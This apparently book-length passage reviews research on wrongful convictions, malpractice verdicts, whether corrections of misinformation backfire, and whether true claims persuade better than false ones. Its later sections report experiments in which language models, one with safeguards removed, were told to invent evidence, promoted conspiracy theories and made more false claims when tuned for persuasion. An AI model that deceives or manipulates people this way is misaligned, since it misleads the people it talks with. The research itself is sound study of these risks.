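Exonerations based on new evidence can reveal mistakes that everyone at the trial shared. But most wrongful convictions never come to light, so counting the known ones gives far too low a rate. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim "silly". The calculation divided known exonerations, almost all of them for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion.

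Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That is 1.6%, but many of the others had been on death row for only a few years, and more than a third had been resentenced to prison. Once the threat of execution was gone, the exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate on death row, presumably because fewer people were still looking for mistakes.

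The researchers therefore estimated how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 20 in the first ten years. Of the remaining 980, 480 then have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment and 500 stay on death row. In the next ten years, courts exonerate 10 of those 500, or 2%. The raw total is 30 exonerations, or 3% of the original 1,000. If all 980 had stayed on death row and been exonerated at the same 2% rate, about 20 would have been exonerated in the second decade, bringing the total to about 40, or 4%.

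Gross and colleagues applied this reasoning continuously over time, with a method medical researchers use to study survival. They estimated that 4.1% of people would be exonerated if they spent 21.4 years under threat of execution (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

The method makes the doubtful assumption that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Courts and governors may be more willing to spare someone whose guilt seems uncertain, while executed prisoners are less likely to be innocent than those who remain. Gross and colleagues recalculated the rate assuming that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that those resentenced to prison would have had twice the average chance of exoneration. The result was 4.4%, close to the original estimate.

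Some exonerated people may be guilty, since exoneration is a legal decision. If 10% of them were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the calculation also counts as guilty everyone who stays on death row for 21.4 years without being exonerated. Gross and colleagues think this second error is larger, so they call 4.1% conservative. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) has since counted 202 exonerations from death row since 1973, up from the 143 known when Gross and colleagues wrote.

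### Testing old evidence in Virginia

Exonerations usually require someone to take up a prisoner's case. A study in Virginia instead tested biological evidence that had survived in old case files, whether or not anyone had claimed to be innocent. The convictions dated from 1973 to 1987, before DNA testing was available.

According to the National Institute of Justice, the study included 422 convictions for sexual assault. In 227 of them, testing could determine whether the DNA came from the convicted person. In 33 of those, the results excluded him and supported exoneration. That is 8% of all 422 convictions, or 15% of the 227 with a clear result. The error rate for all the convictions would be 8% if every conviction with an unclear result was correct, and 15% if errors were as common among the unclear cases as among the others.

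The Death Penalty Information Center (2012) notes that evidence outside the laboratory files could still point to some of these men, though the researchers thought this would be relatively rare. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (2017), Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues examined 714 murder and sexual assault convictions and estimated that DNA evidence would support a claim of wrongful conviction in 11.6% of them.

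These figures are close to Spencer's estimate that 10% of the juries' convictions in the NCSC trials were wrong. But the crimes, decades and methods all differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. DNA testing before trial should prevent some mistakes like those found in Virginia, particularly when a victim identifies a stranger. It helps less in murder cases. Gross and colleagues report that DNA testing after conviction led to only 13% of death-row exonerations.

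### What went wrong in the known cases

Exonerations also give some evidence of why courts convict innocent people. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American university project, had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, according to excerpts from its annual report in *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 39 of the convictions. In 31 cases no crime had occurred, for example because an accident or suicide had been mistaken for murder.

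The Registry found official misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases, according to the same report, quoted by Levy (2026) in *National Registry*. In 55 cases, officials had failed to disclose evidence that helped the defendant. Witness tampering occurred in 42, and perjury by an official in 30. Many cases involved more than one kind of misconduct.

Withholding evidence undermines the main argument for adversarial procedure, since the defence can't show jurors a document it has never seen. Like Krone, Subramanyam Vedam was convicted twice. Pennsylvania juries found him guilty in 1983 and 1988 of murdering a friend. He had spent more than 40 years in prison when he was exonerated in 2025, after his lawyers found mistakes in the state's analysis of the bullet wounds and evidence that undermined a key witness.

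The Registry's figures don't show how much each problem raises the risk of a wrongful conviction. For withheld evidence, for example, we would also need to know how often officials withhold it when the defendant is guilty. Misconduct may also be overrepresented because it gives lawyers grounds for reopening a case, whereas they have less to find if the jury believed an honest but mistaken witness.

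Official misconduct did not appear as a cause in any of the 15 Dutch exonerations examined in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. Seven involved false confessions and five involved false or misleading forensic evidence. Dutch criminal procedure is largely inquisitorial, but 15 cases are too few to show that this procedure prevents misconduct. Dutch investigators may also be less likely to look for misconduct or record it.

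### Malpractice claims and independent doctors

Exonerations reveal only wrongful convictions, but in civil cases researchers can look for mistakes in favor of either side. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers decided whether the patient had suffered an injury and whether a medical error had caused it. They could see the outcome of each claim but were told to ignore it.

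Patients received payment in 73% of the 889 claims where the reviewers found an injury caused by error, and in 28% of the 515 where they found an injury but no error. Overall, the outcome matched the reviewers' opinion in about 73% of claims. Paying every claim would have matched it in about 62%. Valid claims that went unpaid made up 16% of all claims, and invalid claims that were paid made up 10%.

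Only 15% of these claims reached a verdict. Patients won 21% of those and 61% of the claims resolved out of court.

Philip Peters's *Doctors & Juries* (2007) and *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims* (2009) bring together studies that compare jury verdicts with independent doctors' opinions.

| Evidence of negligence, according to reviewers | Patient wins | Doctor wins |
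|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Close | About 30% | About 70% |
| Strong | About 50% | About 50% |

Juries in malpractice trials respond to the quality of care. A doctor's chance of winning is 30 to 40 percentage points higher when the evidence of negligence is weak than when it is strong. Doctors with strong defences nearly always win, but patients with strong claims win much less often than the evidence seems to warrant. These results contradict the common belief that sympathetic jurors punish careful doctors.

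The burden of proof can explain why doctors win most of the close cases, since a patient should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. It explains the outcomes of the strong cases less well. Peters suggests that doctors have more resources and higher social standing, and that jurors give them the benefit of the doubt and dislike people who seem to profit from an injury.

The reviewers can be wrong too. If they misjudged one case in five, juries that decided every case correctly would appear to be wrong in one case in five. A patient must also prove that the doctor's negligence caused her injury, so a verdict against her can be correct even when reviewers are right that the care was poor.

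### The cases that never reach a jury

All these estimates depend on which disputes go to trial. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people usually settle clear cases and go to trial over close ones.

Suppose a patient is suing a doctor for $500,000 and a trial would cost each side $50,000. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, she expects a trial to leave her with $400,000. If the doctor's insurer agrees about her chances, it expects a trial to cost $500,000. Both would do better to settle for an amount in between. A trial makes sense only if the patient's estimate of her chances is more than 20 percentage points above the insurer's. Such a large disagreement is unlikely when the evidence is overwhelming, but easy to imagine when it is mixed.

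Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials if both sides had the same amount at stake, whatever share of all claims was valid. A win rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence about whether juries favour plaintiffs. Patients' lower win rate in malpractice trials may be partly due to unequal stakes. A doctor whose reputation is at risk has more reason to settle a case he might lose and to fight one he will probably win.

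This selection can make juries look worse than they would on a random sample of disputes. Spencer cites a reanalysis of some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, in which judge and jury agreed in 91% of the cases the judge called clear and 59% of those the judge called close. Applying the simple formula to each group gives accuracies of about 95% and 72%. Courts that try more close cases will therefore seem less accurate even if their jurors are just as able.

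The selection of cases for trial also complicates comparisons between places. In the NCSC data, judges and juries agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in the Phoenix area, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that if Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers there will take that into account when they decide which cases to bring to trial.

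The strong malpractice claims that reach a jury are the ones that insurers refused to settle. Some probably had a weakness that the reviewers missed or thought unimportant. If juries also heard the claims that insurers settled quickly, patients with strong evidence would probably win more than half the time.

The 4.1% estimate for death sentences can't be applied to other felonies or to people convicted of capital murder who weren't sentenced to death. Gross and colleagues suggest that the authorities pursue murders even when the evidence is weak, which may make wrongful convictions more common than in other felonies. But jurors who still doubt a defendant's guilt are less likely to sentence him to death, so the error rate is probably higher among people convicted of capital murder who received a lesser sentence.

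About 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, usually without anyone presenting evidence in court. Many of these defendants are plainly guilty, but some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence or get out of jail sooner. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory had tested what the police found on them. The tests later showed that they were not illegal drugs.

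## Whether corrections and fact-checks change beliefs

Jurors have to hear both sides and reach a verdict, but people who see a public correction can ignore it and never have to decide who is right. They may also have a political stake in the answer. After 2010, many journalists and researchers also feared a backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly.

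### A correction that made things worse

The fear came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news report. In it, President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students' version also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles or active weapons programme just before the invasion.

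The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them before American forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

The next spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested more claims on 197 students. A correction made conservatives more likely to believe that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, with 67% believing it after reading the correction, compared with 36% of those who didn't read one. Corrections didn't backfire among liberals, but telling students that Bush had not banned stem cell research, only limited federal funding for it, changed the minds of conservatives and centrists and had no significant effect on liberals.

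Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people silently argue against unwelcome facts. Someone who thinks of enough objections may end up with more reasons for their view than they started with.

The evidence was weaker than its later fame implied. If the conservatives in the first experiment were split about evenly between the two versions, the doubling came from the answers of about five people. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since a reader who has just learned that Iraq had no weapons when the Americans arrived may reconcile this with his existing beliefs by agreeing that Saddam Hussein hid them. Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with a simpler question, and this time the correction made conservatives more accurate. They gave the new wording and the war's declining importance to conservatives as possible reasons.

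### Larger tests find almost no backfire

Wood and Porter (2019) tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They chose 52 issues on which a backfire seemed likely and corrected misleading statements American politicians had made about them. According to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. No issue produced a backfire in any of the three groups.

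Other researchers got similar results. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash in three survey experiments. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which belief in false political claims stayed below its starting level after an explanation.

Nyhan and Reifler then ran a further experiment with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a false statement by Donald Trump about crime made the beliefs of both his supporters and his opponents more accurate. By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) adds that journalists had exaggerated the original finding, which appeared in only two of the five experiments he and Reifler ran.

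### How measurement error can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and suspected that some careful experiments had found a backfire because their measurements were unreliable. Studies that measured a belief with a single question found a backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for studies that combined several questions.

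Suppose a woman usually rates her belief in a myth at 3 out of 10, but carelessly marks 1 on a survey. She then reads a correction that has no effect on her and marks 3. The correction appears to have backfired, although she has only returned to her usual answer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the effect is largest for unreliable questions and for people whose first answers were extreme.

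When corrections that threatened people's worldview backfired, they did so almost exclusively in subgroups, such as Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and the subgroups varied from study to study. If a correction has no effect on anyone and a researcher checks ten independent subgroups, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change in the wrong direction.

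Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether unreliable measurement explains why corrections sometimes seem to backfire and strengthen false beliefs. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Some received corrections after their first ratings. No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. The claims that seemed to backfire most had the least stable ratings among people who received no correction (the correlations between reliability and backfire were −0.61 and −0.73). How important people considered a claim didn't predict backfire, contrary to the original theory.

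A second theory is that a correction can backfire by repeating the myth. Someone who reads that apricot seeds do not cure cancer may later remember only a link between apricot seeds and cancer. Repeating a claim without correcting it makes it seem truer, but Swire-Thompson and her colleagues found little or no evidence that this happens when a clear correction accompanies the claim. They cite a meta-analysis of ten studies, which found that repeating the myth did not significantly change how well the correction worked. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to reproduce one of the best-known backfire results of this kind. The attempt used more reliable measures and a one-week delay, and it also found no backfire.

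### How far a correction moves people

Corrections have moderate effects. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Combining the results, they estimated that a fact-check lowered belief in a false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Seeing the false claim had raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

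*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The experiments used 21 false claims then circulating and real corrections from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. On a 100-point scale, seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average, and adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. People who saw both therefore believed the claim about 6 points less than people who saw neither.

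Nyhan's summary of earlier meta-analyses is similar, but he notes that effects are smaller for real-world politics. He also notes that published averages may be too high because studies with positive results are easier to publish.

The fact-checks had more than twice the effect of the false claims (10.5 against 4.3), but truth may not account for the whole difference. The fact-checks carried a logo and a verdict such as "Pants on Fire", always came after the false claim and set out to refute it. Many participants had probably seen the false claims before, so seeing them again would have had less effect. To measure a truth advantage, researchers would also have to show people a false "fact-check" of a true claim, made with equal skill and authority.

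Some of the movement comes from people who had not made up their minds. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?* gives figures for young people in China who read a fact-check of a false story:

| Attitude to the story | Before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Believed it | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| Disbelieved it | 43.1% | 65.4% |
| Not sure | 31.8% | 16.9% |

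The share of people who were unsure fell by 15 points, while the share who believed the story fell by only 7. Answers barely changed in a comparison group that saw no fact-check. But that group was much less sceptical at the start, when only 18.7% disbelieved the story, so comparing the two groups' final answers would greatly exaggerate the fact-check's effect.

### What lingers and what wears off

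False information may keep affecting people's reasoning after a credible correction, even one they accept. This is called the continued influence effect. Suppose a newspaper reports that a restaurant closed because of food poisoning, then explains the next day that the real cause was a burst pipe. A reader may remember the correction but still feel uneasy about the kitchen when a friend suggests eating there. Asking her only whether she believes the first report would not reveal this unease.

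According to Nyhan, the corrections that work include those that supply a different causal explanation. This fits the story model of jurors' reasoning. If a correction only rules out food poisoning, the reader's story no longer explains the closure. Saying that a burst pipe caused it supplies the missing explanation.

The effects of corrections also fade. Coppock and colleagues questioned people again at least a week later and found that 66% of the original effect remained. In the panels they followed for longer, half remained after more than two weeks. These follow-ups compared people who had seen both the claim and the correction with people who had seen neither. The two groups differed by only about 6 points at the start, so the lasting benefit was probably 3 or 4 points.

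Other estimates are lower. Coppock and colleagues report that Porter and Wood still detected an effect on 11 of 17 issues after two weeks, at about 40% of its original size. The figure was 39% in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, based on experiments from the summer of 2021. Carey and colleagues (2022), who tested fewer claims, found that corrections about COVID-19 had no lasting effect on accuracy in the United States or Great Britain.

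The effect of even very strong evidence can fade. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that belief in his American birth rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. He attributes such relapses partly to politicians and media who keep repeating the false claim. Voters may hear a claim repeated for months after a single correction, whereas jurors decide within days or weeks of hearing the evidence.

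### Corrections that never arrive

In most experiments, researchers make sure that people see the correction, but few people see corrections outside experiments. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' web browsing in the weeks before the 2016 election, which found that fewer than half of those who visited an untrustworthy website also visited one of the main national fact-checking sites. Of those who read an untrustworthy article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

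If those readers had responded like the participants in the 2020 experiments, the fact-checks would have lowered average belief among all readers of the false articles by about 0.3 points out of 100. Showing corrections to a larger share of readers could therefore matter much more than improving the wording.

People who choose to read corrections may also differ from people whom researchers pay to read them. Skeptical Science's *EGU2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a website that rebuts climate change myths, where visitors could answer questions before and after reading a rebuttal. Between November 2021 and July 2025, the site invited 858,016 visitors, and 13,432 (1.6%) agreed to take part and completed the first survey. The participants were real readers of the site, but they were probably unusually willing to answer surveys.

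### New facts, old opinions

A successful correction may not change people's political opinions. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, neither the false claims nor the fact-checks moved feelings about the politicians and groups involved by even a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Trump's supporters accepted the correction about crime without liking him any less. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports the same pattern in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, where corrections of pro-invasion claims made people more accurate but did not change their views of the war.

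People can often fit a new fact into an old opinion. Someone who learns that unemployment has risen under a president she supports may blame his predecessor. Many people also adopt a false claim because it suits an opinion they already hold, so they can give up the claim and keep the opinion.

One exception, cited by Coppock and colleagues, is a 2017 experiment by Wintersieck in which people rated a candidate's debate performance more highly after a fact-check showed that his statements were accurate. That rating was more closely tied to the disputed facts than a general feeling about a politician is. A verdict is tied more closely still, since it may depend on a single fact, such as where the defendant was at nine o'clock. Even so, jurors can notice a flaw in the evidence without changing their verdicts.

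### Answering a denier in public

A written fact-check usually reaches people after the false claim has spread, but a scientist in a broadcast debate can answer the claim immediately. Some scientists refuse to join these debates because they fear that false balance will make the other side look respectable.

Schmid and Betsch (2019) tested what a reply achieves, in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who rejected the scientific evidence, in most cases on vaccination. In one, he argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine against a made-up disease until it was 100% safe. Schmid and Betsch then varied the response:

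- **No reply.** The scientist was absent.
- **Rebutting the content.** The scientist gave the facts, for example about how laboratories check each batch of the vaccine.
- **Exposing the technique.** The scientist explained that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe.
- **Both.** The scientist did both in the same reply.

A vaccine denier did the most damage to people's attitudes and to their intention to get vaccinated when no one replied. Rebutting the denier's claims reduced the damage to attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and to intentions by 0.33. Exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques reduced both by 0.31, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above 62% of it. Doing both was not reliably better than doing either alone. Replies did not backfire among American conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines. The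 denier influenced these groups most, and the replies seemed to help them most, though the comparisons between groups were exploratory.

But even when the scientist replied, the audience usually ended up further from the scientific position than before the debate, though not as far as when they heard the denier alone. Schmid and Betsch therefore advised scientists to take part if the denier would appear anyway, but to refuse if that would cancel the event.

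In these experiments the scientist spoke last and the denier could not reply. A real denier could accuse the scientist of using tricks too, and the audience would have to decide which accusation was fair. Schmid and Betsch also measured attitudes and intentions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether the benefit lasted or whether anyone got vaccinated.

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) studied social media arguments about vaccines and genetically modified food in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Hostility had at most a small effect on how persuasive either side was.

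### The cost to true claims

Most of this research measures only whether people stop believing false claims. Researchers also have to ask about true claims to tell whether a warning makes people better at distinguishing true claims from false ones (sensitisation) or more distrustful of both.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested existing methods of fighting misinformation in experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. The methods lowered belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

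Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the claims people see are false. Suppose 5 claims in 100 are false, and a campaign against misinformation lowers belief in false claims from 40% to 30% and belief in true claims from 80% to 78%. For every 100 claims, a reader would on average believe 0.5 fewer false ones and 1.9 fewer true ones. If 50 of the 100 were false, the reader would believe 5 fewer false claims and 1 fewer true claim.

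## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Experiments on fact-checks can't isolate how much being true helps a claim persuade, because that requires the same persuader to argue sometimes for the truth and sometimes for a falsehood, with equal skill. People find this hard, but a language model will often argue for whichever side it is assigned.

The research began by testing only arguments for the true side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people told a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The chatbot replied with facts that addressed that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

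*Science* has since warned readers about errors in the study's public data and inconsistent screening of participants. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers' corrected analysis gave similar results, which the journal was still evaluating. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

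But the study can't show that the truth of the facts mattered. Invented evidence might have worked as well.

### The same model on both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether true claims persuade better than false ones. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for one usually meant arguing for a falsehood. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

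| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate statements only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The true side's advantage was −1.5 points of belief in the first experiment and +1.0 in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, and the confidence intervals make an advantage of more than about 4 points for either side unlikely. Among the newer models, Gemini persuaded better when arguing for the truth, while Claude and Grok persuaded slightly better when arguing for the conspiracy.

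The truth had one advantage that the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory moved many people slightly, while refuting it led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

Participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so the model's arguments for a theory partly matched what they already thought. They rated these arguments as stronger than the arguments against the theory and said they contained more new information. These differences may have hidden a modest advantage for true claims.

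What people were willing to say in public shifted much more towards the truth than away from it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who said they would post a message supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by about 9 points, and the rise was not statistically significant with either model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they share than over what they privately believe.

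### Persuading with accurate statements only

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its success at promoting conspiracies by more than half, while its success at refuting them barely changed. The true side now had an advantage of about 6 points.

Part of the truth's advantage came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory it was told to promote. This happened in 15% of those conversations, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in these cases. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, with about 64% of its earlier effect. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the truth's advantage was about 3 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 6.

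So a model can still mislead people without saying much that is false. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy by about 11 points. Suppose someone wants to show that a factory poisoned a river. He can truthfully report that the fish died, that an inspector resigned the same week and that the company refused to comment, while leaving out that a heatwave had killed the fish in every river nearby. A judge who checked each statement would find little wrong. She would need somebody to mention the heatwave, and Milgrom and Roberts give that job to the opponent.

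The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when it was told to promote them and allowed to make things up. Belief in them fell by 14 points. As with the fines in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, listeners were protected because the speaker was more honest, but they got no better at recognising a lie.

### Questions with a right answer

In the conspiracy experiments, the truth was almost always on the sceptical side. Quiz questions avoid that pattern. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion.

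| Persuader | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

By these figures, Claude's side won about 82% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, a gap of 37 points. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so a persuader whom everyone ignored would have had a gap of about 40 points. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that true claims persuade better. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 when it lied. Paid human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

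However, a truthful persuader had fewer answers to change than a lying one. Only about 30 answers in 100 would have been wrong without persuasion, and Claude corrected a net 12 of them, or 41%. When it lied, it spoiled a net 15 of the 70 that would have been right, or 22%. On this measure, truthful persuasion was about twice as effective. But presumably many people who would have answered correctly knew the answer, while many who would have been wrong were guessing and had little reason to resist persuasion.

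Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked at how sure people were of their answers. Students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and on average got only about half of them right. GPT-4.5 then discussed five of the questions with each student. When it challenged an answer the student was unsure of, it won 76% of the time when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment also found no advantage for the truth on such questions.

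Across the two experiments, however, the model changed students' minds in their first conversations 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These conversations were about answers the students had been very confident in, and the model had no track record yet. The analysis was exploratory, but the 27-point advantage plausibly arises because someone who is sure of a right answer often knows something that conflicts with the lie. If so, the truth has the smallest advantage with judges who know the least.

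In a third experiment, the model often talked students out of correct answers that they had given with 95% confidence on average. It had first discussed four other questions with them and been either right about all four or wrong about all four. When the researchers had revealed the right answer after each of these conversations, the model changed the minds of 67% of students if it had been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. Feedback therefore protected students from a model that had been wrong, but made them easier to mislead if it had been right.

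### More claims, less accuracy

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, training a model to persuade may make it less truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. The models persuaded best when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence. But one version of GPT-4o got only 62% of its claims right under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, open-source models shifted opinions by an extra 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

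The falsehoods may have been a side effect of making so many claims, since a model that has to produce dozens of them may run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, making more false claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

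Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found further evidence that the number of claims matters. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied.

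None of the four 2026 experiments varied whether the persuader's position was true. In three, persuaders argued for fixed positions on British policy, and in the fourth they asked for donations to Save the Children. The 2025 experiments were also about political opinions. Both projects can show how the accuracy of individual claims relates to persuasion, but not whether a true conclusion is easier to defend than a false one.

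### What could favour the truth, or the lie

An honest advocate usually has more real evidence to draw on, and true statements can't contradict each other. A liar who faces questions has to invent answers that fit everything he has already said and everything the listener knows, so each answer is another chance to get caught. In the experiment that restricted the model to accurate statements, the case for a conspiracy became much less persuasive, which supports the point about evidence.

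People who argue for false claims may also become less persuasive over time. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success at arguing for right ones did not reliably fall. People who had confidently stuck to a right answer against Claude's advice followed its later advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. However, their arguments for the opposite positions tended to get higher quality ratings, and the positions a model favours aren't always true.

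On the other hand, a liar can use every fact that suits him and make up the rest. He can tailor an invention to the listener, while an honest speaker has to report what happened, which may be complicated or dull. Refuting a lie also tends to take longer than telling it. Saying "the inspector took a bribe" takes two seconds, but showing that he didn't may require his bank records and an accountant to explain them.

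Suppose two speakers have equal time, and refuting a claim takes as long as making four. If one speaker makes 40 claims, 12 of them lies, the other can refute ten of the lies, but that leaves two unanswered and no time to argue her own side. An AI that writes refutations instantly doesn't remove this problem, because a human judge still has to read them.

The outcome depends on what the listener concludes from the first few refutations. If he decides that the liar can't be trusted, the liar's opponent may need to expose only two or three lies and can spend the rest of her time on her own case. If he judges each claim separately, or decides that both speakers are probably exaggerating, flooding him with claims will work. The quiz takers did become more wary of Claude, but they had recognised its errors themselves and didn't have to decide whether to believe a rival's accusation.

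### Why one speaker is not a contest

In all these comparisons of true and false arguments, the listener heard one persuader at a time. Suppose a true case and a false case each move an undecided listener by 12 points when she hears it alone. We can't predict from this where she will end up after hearing both. If the effects add up, she ends where she began. If the honest speaker can discredit the false evidence and the liar can't damage the true evidence, she ends up close to the truth. If the liar can make sound evidence look doubtful, she may end up further from it.

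The corrections in the conspiracy experiments are the closest thing to an opponent's reply. After the model without safeguards had raised belief by 13.6 points, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. Another model then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12 points below their starting level, so the false case may have had some lasting effect, although the two groups heard different arguments against the theory.

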